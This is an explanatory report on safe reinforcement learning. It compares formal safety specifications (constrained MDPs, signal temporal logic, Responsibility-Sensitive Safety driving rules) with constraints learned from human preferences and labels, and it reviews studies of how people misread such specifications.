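# Safe reinforcement learning from human preferences: can human judgements of safety replace a formal specification?

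## What do "safe" and "specified" mean in reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, called the agent, acts in an environment and after each action receives a number that measures how well it did. Over many attempts, it adjusts its behaviour to increase these numbers. Engineers use the method to control robots and industrial plants, and the developers of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude use a version of it to shape their models' answers. In safe reinforcement learning, the agent should also avoid causing harm along the way.

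Someone has to tell a reinforcement learning agent what to avoid. Its designers can write a formal specification, a statement of what counts as safe that a machine can check without human input. Or people can judge examples of the agent's behaviour, and the agent can learn from those judgements. Whether the judgements can replace the specification depends on what each contains and on what "safe" means.

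In an invented example, a delivery robot carries parcels along an office corridor where someone is standing with their back to it. The robot can make a fast pass, driving past at 2 m/s and leaving 0.6 m between itself and the person's back. Or it can make a slow pass, waiting until the person turns and sees it, then driving past at 0.3 m/s with a gap of 0.45 m.

### Rewards, costs and limits

The usual mathematical framework for such a problem is the Markov decision process. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next after each action, a reward function and a discount factor. For the robot, a state could hold its position and speed along with the person's position, and an action could be a command to the wheels. The reward function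 gives each state and action a number, say 10 for a delivered parcel and a small deduction for every second the delivery takes.

A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. It may be random, choosing one action 70% of the time and another 30%. One run of the agent produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions from start to finish, and a short piece of a trajectory is a segment. The agent tries to find the policy with the highest expected total reward. The discount factor, γ, makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as the same reward now.

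Nothing so far keeps the robot away from people. A designer could subtract a penalty from the reward whenever it comes close to someone, but Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), gave two reasons to doubt that this is enough. First, a designer cannot work out beforehand which size of penalty corresponds to the safety they want. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Second, a fixed penalty does nothing to keep the agent safe during training, when it is still trying things out. They proposed that researchers use a reward function for the task and a separate constraint for safety.

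The constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, does this. It adds a cost function c, which gives each state and action a number for how unsafe it is, and a limit d on the total. The agent's problem is then to

maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)]  subject to  E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d,

where r is the reward, sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, and E stands for the average over all the trajectories that the policy might produce. A CMDP can have several cost functions, each with its own limit.

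Suppose the robot's designers set a cost of 1 for every tenth of a second that it spends within 0.5 m of a person, with no discounting, and allow an expected total of 5 per run. The fast pass has a cost of 0. The slow pass keeps the robot within that distance for about a second and a half, so its cost is 14 or 15. A policy that always chose the slow pass would break the limit, but one that chose it in one run out of three would average just under 5 and satisfy the constraint, even though a third of its runs would bring the robot within half a metre of a person.

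When a constraint limits expected cost, a policy can count as safe and still exceed the limit in individual runs. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) gives the example of a chemical process with a maximum temperature, where the guarantee is statistical and the constraint "does not prohibit individual constraint violations". Expected cost also does not show how the cost is spread across runs. A policy that incurs a cost of 5,000 in one run out of a thousand and nothing in the rest has the same expected cost as one that incurs a cost of 5 in every run.

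Designers can also set stricter constraints, by limiting the probability that the total cost passes some value or the average cost over the worst few percent of runs. They can also require the cost to stay under a limit at every step, which Kushwaha and colleagues call an instantaneous constraint. Their examples are mostly cases where a single violation is unacceptable, such as a torque that would break a robot's arm, a drone leaving its permitted band of altitude, or a car getting closer to another car than a minimum distance. Such limits are difficult to learn by trial and error, so engineers often enforce them with a separate filter that blocks or corrects an action before the machine carries it out.

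A common training method for the ordinary CMDP has the agent maximise r − λc while the training program adjusts the penalty λ. The program raises λ when the expected cost is above the limit d and lowers it when the expected cost is below d. If the robot's expected cost is 15, the limit is 5 and the step size is 0.1, the next update raises λ by 1. The designer no longer has to guess the penalty, but the agent may well break the limit many times before λ settles.

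The designer still has to supply c and d. Ray and colleagues addressed the criticism that constraints only move the design problem from the reward to the cost function, because a badly designed cost function can make an agent as unsafe as a badly designed reward. They answered that people can teach an agent its costs, much as they can teach it a reward.

### A formula about time

A cost function scores one moment at a time, and the CMDP adds up the scores. Many requirements instead concern order and timing, such as visiting the kitchen every hour or staying out of the lab until the alarm is off. Temporal logic is a formal language for stating such requirements. In the older version, linear temporal logic, the basic statements are either true or false at each moment. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) gives as one example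 "The robot is at a safe distance from a human", but somebody still has to decide what distance is safe.

Signal temporal logic, or STL, requires a number there. It goes back to Maler and Nickovic (2004), in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*, and its basic statements compare a measured quantity with a threshold. Larger formulas combine these with "and", "not" and a few words about time: "always", "eventually" and "until", each of which can carry a time window such as "within 60 seconds". The robot's rule, that it should always stay at least 0.5 m from any person, becomes

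always (distance to the nearest person − 0.5 ≥ 0).

A trajectory either satisfies an STL formula or violates it. STL also defines a number, called robustness, that measures by how much. It is positive if the trajectory satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. The robustness of an "always" formula is the smallest margin at any moment of the run, and for "eventually" it is the largest. Joining two formulas with "and" gives the smaller of their robustness values, and "not" reverses the sign.

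The fast pass scores higher here. The robot is about 2.09 m from the person one second before it draws level, 0.6 m away when it is level, and 2.09 m away one second later. Subtracting 0.5 m gives margins of 1.59, 0.10 and 1.59 m, and the smallest of these is the robustness, +0.10 m. In the slow pass, the distances at the same three moments are 0.54, 0.45 and 0.54 m, so the margins are 0.04, −0.05 and 0.04 m and the robustness is −0.05 m. Also requiring the robot to eventually come within 1 m of the mail room would not change this ranking. If both runs end 0.3 m from the mail room, that requirement has a margin of 0.7 m. Joining the requirements with "and" means taking the smaller margin, which in both runs is still the one for distance from the person.

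Robustness depends only on the worst moment, so a robot that hovers 0.45 m from someone for ten minutes gets the same robustness as one that passes at that distance in a second and a half. The hovering robot's CMDP cost would be hundreds of times higher. Two formal specifications built on the same half-metre limit can therefore rank behaviour differently.

Engineers accept these rigidities because a formula makes proof possible. Given a model of the robot and a formula, a planning program can search for a path that provably satisfies the formula, or for the path with the greatest robustness. Tumova and colleagues acknowledge that these strong guarantees often require strong assumptions, such as a perfect model of the robot and its surroundings, cautious formulations, or a great deal of computing.

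A driving rule illustrates what such a proof covers. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes the rule, which engineers at Mobileye and Intel devised for a car that follows another in a single lane. It computes a minimum gap from the two speeds, the follower's response time and the braking power of both cars. Hasuo's example values are a response time of 0.3 s, acceleration of at most 2 m/s² during that time, comfortable braking at 4 m/s² for the follower and emergency braking at 8 m/s² for the leader. With these values, two cars travelling at 20 m/s need a gap of about 34 m. If the gap is larger than the minimum and the follower brakes as the rule prescribes, no collision occurs. The proof of this theorem takes about a page.

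The theorem holds only if the leading car brakes at 8 m/s² or less, so it doesn't cover one that stops dead against a fallen tree. No rule can prevent every collision. Hasuo's example is a car hit by a comet, but a more ordinary one is a car hit because the vehicles around it close in. The proofs therefore assume that other drivers behave responsibly. Hasuo calls it unrealistic to expect such rules to eliminate accidents, and sees part of their value in determining who was to blame.

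### What a judgement contains

People can supply information about safety in two simple forms. A preference is a person's choice between two trajectories, or between two answers from a language model. A safety label is a person's judgement that a single trajectory or answer is safe or unsafe. Neither requires the person to know about cost functions or to give a reason.

To turn preferences into numbers, researchers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each option has a hidden score, and the chance that a person prefers one option to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, write it for costs, where lower is better:

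P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(C(B) − C(A)))),

with C(A) and C(B) the total costs of the two trajectories. Say the fast pass has a learned cost of 2 and the slow pass a learned cost of 1. The difference is 1, and 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) is 0.73, so the model predicts that 73% of choices will favour the slow pass. Equal costs would give 50%, and a difference of 3 would give 95%. Learning runs the other way, from choices to costs: the training program looks for the cost function under which the choices that people actually made are most probable.

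Costs of 12 and 11 would also give 73%. Preferences determine the differences between costs but not their overall level, so they cannot establish the limit between safe and unsafe on their own. A person can prefer the slow pass and still think that neither should happen. Safety labels help locate the limit. Li and colleagues treat a label as a comparison with an imaginary trajectory exactly on the limit. If they set the limit at zero, the chance that a person calls a trajectory with cost C safe is 1 / (1 + e^C). That is 27% for the slow pass, which has a cost of 1, and 12% for the fast pass. With these numbers, most people would prefer the slow pass, but most would also call it unsafe.

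A learned constraint consists of a cost function and limit inferred from human judgements. It can replace c and d in the CMDP without any other change to the problem.

### Three things that "safe" can mean

"Safe" has several meanings in reinforcement learning. Ray and colleagues list work that considers an agent safe if it never enters a state that people have labelled unsafe, if it acts in accordance with human preferences, or if it can always return to where it was, so that its mistakes are reversible. None of these definitions is based on counting injuries. In their view, safety work aims to reduce harm and does so in practice by avoiding hazards, the circumstances that lead to harm. That seems right, and it means that a safety constraint normally limits hazards rather than directly limiting the harm it is meant to prevent.

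A more useful division for this report comes from Linard's *Reinforcement Learning and Human-Robot Interaction* (KTH, 2022 course). It separates objective safety (the actual risk of harm, as recorded in real situations), normative safety (compliance with standards and good practice) and perceived safety (a person's own sense of the risk). Suppose a manufacturer fits a car with a new sensor to prevent collisions. Fitting the sensor concerns normative safety, counting accidents with and without it measures objective safety, and asking drivers whether they trust it measures perceived safety.

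Road engineers distinguish between nominal safety, which is whether a road meets design standards, and substantive safety, which is how many crashes actually occur on it. The safety researcher Ezra Hauer named these concepts in 1999. The US standard for an interstate highway lane, for example, is a width of 12 feet, so an 11-foot lane fails. According to the US Federal Highway Administration, a road can meet every design standard and still have a poor crash record, while a road with exceptions to the standards can do well compared with similar roads. The agency says this is partly because many standards are based as much on efficiency and consistency as on safety. Fear of lawsuits still pushes designers towards nominal safety.

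Perceived safety can differ from both. *Integrating Perceptions* (Pandey, Parasuraman and Doshi, 2025) points out that a robot designed so that even its worst collision causes only a minor injury may still frighten people, and that abrupt or unpredictable movement can unsettle someone at an objectively safe distance. The paper contrasts perceived safety with what it calls absolute physical safety, which engineers measure through distance, speed and orientation. A robot can comply with a rule about distance, but whether the rule prevents injuries is a separate empirical question.

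The corridor robot shows how the three meanings differ. The fast pass satisfies the formula by 10 cm and the slow pass violates it by 5 cm. Many people would call the slow pass safe and the fast one unsafe, because in the fast pass a machine rushes up behind someone who does not know it is there. The robot is invented and has no accident record, so the best available guide to its actual risk is some rough physics. At 2 m/s it has about 44 times the kinetic energy that it has at 0.3 m/s. If it can brake at 2 m/s², it needs 1 m to stop from the higher speed and about 2 cm from the lower one, so a person who steps backwards at the wrong moment is in much more danger during the fast pass. However, the narrower gap in the slow pass could well produce more light bumps. Only a count of injuries over a great many passes could show for sure which is safer, though most engineers would probably expect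 it to be the slow one.

In this case the human judgement looks better than the formula, but it would look worse if the robot had worn brakes and a quiet motor. Someone watching a video of the slow pass would see nothing wrong, whereas a formula that included the measured stopping distance would reveal the fault at once. The half-metre formula is also simple to fix once somebody has noticed the problem. A designer could add that the robot must always stay below 0.5 m/s when it is within a metre of a person, and the fast pass would then fail.

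### What a substitute would have to do

For people's judgements of safety to replace a formal specification, a constraint learned from them would at least have to classify trajectories as safe or unsafe in the same way as a good specification. Agreement with a formula counts in favour of a learned constraint only where the formula itself tracks harm, so matching the half-metre formula in classifying the fast pass as safe would not count. Likewise, agreement with people counts only where their judgements track harm.

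It would also have to cover cases that nobody has judged. The half-metre formula gives a value for any trajectory, including one past a child or a person in a wheelchair, though the value may be a poor guide to safety in those cases. People can judge only a limited number of runs, and the learned cost function has to extrapolate to the rest. Its output there depends on which runs they judged.

After training, a machine can evaluate a learned constraint without asking anyone, which makes the constraint an unusual kind of formal specification. A planner could in principle prove that the robot's learned cost never exceeds the limit, but the proof would cover only the learned cost. Hasuo's theorem establishes, under assumptions about other drivers, that no collision occurs. For a learned constraint to provide a comparable guarantee, it would need a further argument that every trajectory under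 its limit keeps people from harm, and preferences and labels do not contain that argument.

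## Why is safety hard to write down in advance?

The corridor robot's fast pass satisfies the half-metre rule because whoever wrote the rule forgot about speed. The mistake is obvious once someone has described the two passes, but a designer writing the rule beforehand has no such description. They have to guess which quantities will matter and what limits to set for places the robot has never been.

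### Omissions, stand-ins and thresholds

Suppose the robot keeps well away from people but scrapes the wall. Its cost function has no term for walls, so it receives no penalty. A designer who notices this can add a term, but then has to decide how large the penalty should be. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, repeat an older remark about how hard it is to put a dollar figure on "scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork". Too large a penalty would keep the robot in the middle of the corridor, where the people are. The designer would then need to add terms for other things, such as trailing cables and doors that ought to stay shut.

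Long lists of requirements also produce conflicts. Berducci and Grosu (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, note that a realistic driving application can involve more than 200 requirements. In their own example, which has five, a cart balances a pole while it moves along a track to a target, and an obstacle hangs over the track. One requirement is to keep the pole upright, but an upright pole would hit the obstacle. The cart has to let the pole lean, pass under the obstacle and bring the pole upright again before it falls. Berducci and Grosu settle such conflicts by ranking safety above reaching the target and the target above comfort, so a cart that cannot get past the obstacle without dropping the pole should stay where it is.

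A constraint on hazards also needs a measurable proxy for harm. In Safety-Gymnasium, a widely used set of test tasks, simulated running robots incur a cost of 1 for every step at which they exceed a set speed. No one can be hurt in the simulation, and that speed may or may not be dangerous in a real room.

Traffic researchers have worked on stand-ins for safety for more than half a century. *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (Singh, Weng and colleagues, 2023) collects 33 measures, published between 1967 and 2022, that apply to a vehicle following another on a straight road. One of the oldest is time to collision, the number of seconds until the vehicles would touch if neither changed speed. The researchers applied 51 variants of the measures to records of ordinary highway driving and of crashes and near misses, and calculated how often each pair agreed.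 The average was 0.65, where 0 is complete disagreement and 1 is complete agreement. Some of the disagreement arises because the measures' inventors had different purposes. But the field has no accepted measure even for this situation, which is about the simplest in driving.

The right threshold also changes with the setting. Half a metre may be enough in an office corridor, but it would leave a robot unable to move in a crowded lift lobby and is probably too little on a hospital ward where people walk with crutches. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes constraints whose limit varies from step to step, as a speed limit does during a drive. Such constraints are easy to handle mathematically, but somebody still has to supply the right limit for each place and moment.

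Rules written in advance can also miss situations that nobody thought of. Hasuo describes driving rules that each cover one scenario, such as following in a lane, cutting in or crossing, and each rule has its own proof. A car in a situation without a rule has no guarantee of safety. Hasuo calls the number of scenarios huge and concedes that the path to a complete set "might seem endless".

### What an expected cost hides

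A designer with a perfect cost function would still have to decide what to limit, because expected cost does not show how the cost is spread across runs. A policy that causes a scrape of cost 1 in every run satisfies an expected-cost limit of 1. So does a policy that causes a disaster of cost 1,000 once in 1,000 runs and no damage otherwise.

Other constraints can tell the two policies apart, though they do not all favour the same one:

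| Constraint | Scrape in every run | Disaster once in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost at most 1 | 1: passes | 1: passes |
| Chance of any damage at most 1% | 100%: fails | 0.1%: passes |
| Chance of a cost above 10 at most 0.01% | 0%: passes | 0.1%: fails |
| Average cost of the worst 10% of runs at most 5 | 1: passes | 10: fails |
| Cost never above 1 | 1: passes | 1,000: fails |

A limit on the probability of violation ignores how bad the violation is. If any damage counts as a violation, the limit can still allow a disaster, so the designer has to choose a threshold for damage as well as a probability. Such limits suit cases where every violation is about equally serious, such as a drone hitting an obstacle. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) developed a training method that accepts these limits and used it to train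 a humanoid robot and a small drone in simulation. The policies then worked on the real machines without further training, and the drone flew between waypoints without a collision. They also proved a bound on violations during training, but the robot experiments did not meet all of the proof's assumptions.

Designers often replace a limit on probability with a limit on expected cost, which is easier to optimise. Wachi and colleagues justify this by showing that the probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most the expected number of steps spent in unsafe states. Keeping that number below 0.01 therefore keeps the probability below 1%. However, the substitute limit can also make the designer reject a policy that meets the original requirement. If a robot spends 200 steps in an unsafe area in one run out of 200, its probability of entering that area is only 0.5%, but its expected number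 of unsafe steps is 1, a hundred times the substitute limit.

The fourth row of the table limits conditional value at risk, or CVaR, the average cost of the worst share of runs. The worst 100 of 1,000 runs of the disaster policy include one with a cost of 1,000, so their average cost is 10. Kushwaha and colleagues suggest such a limit for medical treatment, where side effects can look mild on average even though a few patients suffer badly.

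In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) measured the worst runs of policies from five standard algorithms on Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks, with a cost limit of 25 and 100 test runs for each policy. The average cost of a policy's ten worst runs was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. Most of the policies also exceeded the limit on mean cost. Only one result exactly fits the paper's title, from an algorithm with a mean cost of 19 whose ten worst runs averaged 139. When Tetteh and Fleming trained navigation agents with stricter constraints, including limits on the worst runs, the agents more or less stopped doing the task, and their worst runs still exceeded the limit. On some of the running tasks, the agents did the task and kept their worst runs within the limit. Writing the right constraint therefore does not guarantee an agent that can satisfy it and remain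 useful.

The strictest option requires the cost to stay under the limit in every run, with probability 1. *Saute RL* (2022) pursues this by adding the unspent part of the cost budget to the state, so that the agent can act more carefully as the budget runs down. However, if every movement carries a small chance of an accident, perhaps only a parked robot satisfies the constraint.

Limiting rare events requires estimating how often they happen. A disaster that happens on average once in 1,000 runs has a 90% chance of not appearing in 100 test runs, and a 37% chance of not appearing in 1,000. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that the usual estimators of violation probability and CVaR break down when violations become rare. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) uses extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that extrapolates from fairly bad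 losses to much worse ones. Flood engineers have long used it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood. It should work well if disasters are larger versions of common accidents. The disaster policy in the table has no common accidents, so there would be no smaller losses to extrapolate from.

### What a reward cannot express

Choosing the size of a penalty is difficult, and for some requirements no size is right. The standard reward in reinforcement learning is Markov, meaning it depends only on the current state and action. Abel and colleagues proved that some tasks have no Markov reward.

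One of their examples has two states with two actions in each, like a robot that passes through two corridors in every run and either hurries or goes slowly in each. The designer considers hurrying in both corridors unacceptable and the other three policies equally good. For those three to earn the same total reward, hurrying must earn as much as going slowly in each corridor. But then hurrying in both earns that total too, so any rewards that make the three acceptable policies optimal also make the unacceptable one optimal.

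If the acceptable policies need not tie, the designer can solve this by giving 2 points for going slowly and 1 for hurrying. The acceptable policies then total 4, 3 and 3, and the bad one totals 2, but the agent will always go slowly. The designer can instead add to the state a record of whether the robot has already hurried, much as *Saute RL* adds the remaining budget. This works only if the designer knows which part of the past will matter.

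Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, showed that a single Markov reward cannot rank policies the way a constraint does, except in trivial cases. A single reward can combine objectives such as speed and safety only as a weighted sum, which trades one for the other at the same rate everywhere. A constraint has no fixed rate, because no gain in speed makes up for exceeding the limit, and extra safety within the limit is worth nothing. The result applies to ranking every policy, and a reward can still make any one chosen policy optimal if that policy is deterministic and does not depend on the past. Skalse and Abate consider the whole ranking more important, because training on a complicated task seldom reaches the optimum, so the reward has to rank the imperfect policies that training does reach.

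Caution about risk is similarly hard to express as a reward. Many people would rather have 5 points for certain than an even chance of 11 or nothing, though the gamble averages 5.5. Economists represent this caution with a scale on which each extra point counts for less. Skalse and Abate proved that rewriting a Markov reward cannot do this if the discount factor is at least 0.5, as it nearly always is. The only changes that keep all possible trajectories in the same order are stretching and shifting the scale.

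Skalse and Abate's last class of tasks concerns what an agent could do. "You should always be able to return to the start" is a sensible instruction for a robot, which can follow it without ever returning. A reward depends on what happens, not on what was possible. For one known building, a designer could penalise every place from which the robot cannot get back, but the list of places would be wrong for the next building. Skalse and Abate proved that no ordinary reward expresses such an instruction in every environment. They connect these instructions with side effects, which people often want to avoid because an agent cannot undo them. Linear temporal logic cannot express them either, because its formulas describe only what happens.

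Using human judgements does not by itself avoid these limits. As Skalse and Abate point out, most methods that learn from people's preferences fit a Markov reward to them. If a person judges a robot by whether it could still have stopped, a learned Markov reward will often misrepresent that judgement.

### A formal rule for driving

Engineers can sometimes turn a requirement about what is possible into one about what they can measure now. Whether a car could still stop in time is a fact about possible futures, but with a model of braking it becomes a condition on current speeds and positions. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, the set of driving rules from Mobileye and Intel, works this way. Its rule for following another car requires the gap to exceed

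max(0, vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B).

Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, a is its maximum acceleration during that time, b is its comfortable braking rate, and B is the front car's emergency braking rate.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s. In the worst case, the front car brakes at its maximum rate of 8 m/s², while the rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during its 1 s response time and then brakes at 4 m/s². The rear car covers 21 m while accelerating to 22 m/s and another 60.5 m while braking, for a total of 81.5 m. The front car stops in 25 m, so the minimum gap is 56.5 m.

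With a response time of 0.3 s and everything else the same, the minimum distance is about 34 m. On a wet road that cuts both braking rates by a quarter, the 56.5 m minimum rises to 68 m. The theorem holds for any choice of these numbers and does not determine which are right. According to Hasuo, the right values depend on traffic law, regional custom and the vehicle. The common advice to stay two seconds behind the car in front gives 40 m at this speed, so a car that kept to 56.5 m would leave a gap that other drivers would move into. Hasuo accepts that the rules can sacrifice comfort and progress, and calls for more permissive versions.

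*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) applied some of the RSS rules to a simulated car approaching a crosswalk. A reinforcement learning program controlled the pedestrian's movements and the errors in the car's sensors, and searched for likely ways to cause a collision. At each step, the researchers classified the car's behaviour as proper or improper under the rules.

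In one run, the car braked hard and behaved properly at every step, but the pedestrian and the car's front corner still collided. RSS sets one minimum gap along the road and another across it. It treats a situation as dangerous, and requires a car to respond, only when both gaps are too small. In this run, the gap across the road was too small from the start, but the gap along the road became too small only when the pedestrian was already close, so RSS did not require the car to brake until then. The car then braked as required, but RSS guarantees safety only if everyone follows its rules, and a program searching for crashes controlled the pedestrian.

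The researchers wanted to find crashes for which the car was to blame, and building the RSS rules into the search helped them do that. The search turned up runs such as one in which sensor errors kept the car from stopping at all when a pedestrian walked out in front of it. But the classification fails as a measure of harm, because a pedestrian also gets hit in the run it counts as proper. The test was a simulation with only part of RSS, so it doesn't show how often proper driving ends this way. A careful human driver would probably have slowed down on seeing the pedestrian approach. One of the general principles behind RSS does require drivers to avoid any crash they can avoid without causing another, but it is written in ordinary English, and someone would have to turn it into mathematics for this particular crossing.

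### Trial and error

Specialists developed RSS and proved theorems about it. Most people who specify behaviour for a reinforcement learning agent work less formally. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 experts, 92% of whom had designed their latest reward function by trial and error.

Booth and colleagues watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, design a reward for a small task. An agent spends 200 steps on a grid and should be hungry for as few of them as possible. It can eat only in the corner with food, and only when it is not thirsty. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and then it has to go to another corner to drink. The participants had to choose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 whenever the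 agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise would have been correct, but nearly all of the participants wrote something more elaborate.

The final reward did not encode the task for 53% of participants. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the rewards led to the right behaviour, but only 47% did when food and water were as far apart as possible. Many participants had also fitted their reward to one learning algorithm. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and ended with one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better than the one they kept with at least one standard algorithm.

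The most common cause of the invalid rewards was that people ranked the four states from best to worst and scored them accordingly. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The ranking is reasonable, but the agent maximises total reward, so its best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever. When food and water are nine steps apart, even a lucky round trip, with about ten steps of eating in the middle, averages only about 0.15 per step, compared with 0.3 for drinking.

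The participants had an hour and did not have to write a safety constraint. Professional engineers would spend longer on a real system, but they would also have to deal with far more than four numbers. The same mistake is easy to make with costs. The corridor robot's cost of 1 for every tenth of a second near a person seems reasonable because it penalises being near people, but it also favours rushing past them. A robot that passes someone at 0.45 m incurs a cost of 14 or 15 at 0.3 m/s and only about 2 at 2 m/s.

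People without such training make different errors. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, showed 15 people videos of simple robot tasks and asked them to specify the behaviour, once as a goal and once as a reward. Participants got 82% of the goals and 53% of the rewards wrong. They typically included intermediate steps in the goal, such as holding a suitcase that the robot puts down at the end. In a small follow-up, the researchers added animations that showed which facts had stopped being true, and the error rates fell to 27% for goals and 33% for rewards. Some of the difficulty therefore comes from the tools people have for writing specifications.

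### The case for specifications

Somebody could find and explain every failure described here, and that is a large part of the case for formal specifications. In the crosswalk run, an engineer can point to the clause that delayed the duty to brake and propose a different one. Singh and colleagues could run 51 variants of safety measures on the same records because each has a published definition. If a car relied on a neural network trained on people's judgements, the engineer would know that the network had scored the run as safe but would have no clause to change. However, people may not be good at spotting the flaws in a formula.

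A formula also applies to cases that nobody has seen, but that alone is of little use. The rewards in Booth and colleagues' experiment applied to every layout and were often wrong in the harder ones. RSS has the advantage of a proof, which shows what must be true for the rule to work.

A set of rules can be useful without being complete. In a design Hasuo describes, a complicated controller, which may be a neural network, normally drives the car. When an RSS condition is about to fail, a simpler controller takes over and carries out the response the rule prescribes. The car then has a guarantee in the scenarios that the rules cover, and relies on the complicated controller in the rest. Each new rule extends the guarantee. Hasuo calls proven rules "common assets of humankind" and expects engineers to be able to use them for decades, because a theorem stays true.

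The theorems may last that long, but the numbers in them will not, because brakes, laws and driving habits change. Public rules let competitors, regulators and courts argue about those numbers, which is one reason advocates of RSS have promoted it in work on industry standards. But people can correct a bad rule only after someone notices that it is wrong. A car that follows a bad rule perfectly never violates it, so the evidence has to come from outside the rule, through a crash, a search like the one by Corso and colleagues, or an observer who thinks the car looks dangerous.

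## Can people tell whether a formal specification is safe?

People can also look for mistakes in a rule before any machine follows it, by reading the rule and asking what it allows. Engineers call this validation, as distinct from verification, which checks that a system meets its specification. Computers can do much of the verification, but validation needs people, because only they know what they meant. *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) cites the safety researcher Nancy Leveson's observation that virtually all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements rather than errors in implementing them.

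Researchers who use temporal logic often say that people can read it, unlike a neural network. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed people could interpret temporal logic formulas. Three of the papers cited supporting research from the social sciences, and none had tested the claim on anyone but its own authors.

### A game of capture the flag

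Siu and colleagues then ran their own test with 62 adults. Most were volunteers from the general public, and the researchers also emailed formal methods groups to recruit experts. Participants judged formulas in signal temporal logic (STL) that constrained how a blue team could move in a game of capture the flag on a grid. To win, a blue agent had to reach the flag and bring it home without running into a red agent. Red agents appeared in only some games and never moved.

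Each participant saw 30 cases, drawn at random from 60. Each case consisted of a starting layout and a specification, and participants chose from three answers. A specification was valid if every plan that satisfied it won the game, and invalid if no plan could satisfy it or if some plan could satisfy it and still lose. For example, suppose a formula requires a blue agent to be at the flag at some point and at home at some point. An agent that starts at home, walks to the flag and stops there satisfies the formula but doesn't win, so the specification is invalid.

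On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 cases right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among three answers would give 33%. But half of the specifications were valid, so a participant who answered "valid" every time would have averaged about 50%.

Participants did lean towards approving. More often than not, they judged valid specifications correctly but also approved specifications that let blue lose. Both effects were large. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Approving a bad rule is the more dangerous mistake in a safety review, since rejecting a good one mostly wastes time. It is also an easy mistake to make. Someone who pictures the corridor robot rolling slowly past with a metre to spare will probably approve the half-metre rule, although the fast pass satisfies it too.

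Participants also didn't know when they were wrong. They rated their confidence in each answer on a five-point scale, and their ratings were higher for correct answers by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The 13 who were familiar with formal methods were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong.

Expertise helped a little. Familiarity with formal methods correlated with the score at 0.28, and scores varied a lot among people with that familiarity. Siu and colleagues point out that experts usually work with specifications at a higher level and get little practice in checking them by hand. They suggest that training in auditing or quality assurance, where people look for ways to break rules, may be more useful than training in writing them.

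The researchers presented the specifications as raw formulas, as indented English text and as decision trees. Participants tended to prefer the text, but the format had no significant effect on accuracy, though a study of this size could have missed a modest one. The text version spelled out every symbol in English, so unfamiliar notation can't fully explain the errors.

The 45% reflects more than how well people judge safety, because the task mixed avoiding red agents with winning the game. Someone who missed the flaw in the flag-and-home formula would have made a mistake about winning, and games without red agents had no danger to judge. Most participants were also novices, with 49 of the 62 below the researchers' threshold for familiarity, and none had software to help them. Siu and colleagues do not apply the figure to real robots. However, their formulas had at most 49 symbols, and they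 note that all but the simplest mobile robots would need longer ones.

### "Until" and "always"

*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) examines how often people make mistakes with linear temporal logic, the older relative of STL. The study tested three years of students on a university logic course and 29 researchers who already knew some of the logic. It was prompted by a talk on robot planning that two of the team had attended. The talk opened with a short introduction to the logic, which contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

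Readers often misread the formula "Red until Blue", which describes a panel of coloured lights. It is true only if the blue light comes on at some point and the red light is on at every moment before that. Many people thought it was also true if the red light stayed on forever and the blue light never came on. About half of the students in one round made this mistake when translating formulas into English, and so did two of the researchers.

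The misreading would affect a robot told to stay out of the lab until the alarm is off. If the alarm rings all night and the robot waits outside the whole time, most people would say it obeyed. But it violated the formula "outside the lab until the alarm is off", because the alarm never stopped. A planning program would report that no plan exists or, if the robot could reach the alarm's switch, might produce a plan that turns the alarm off.

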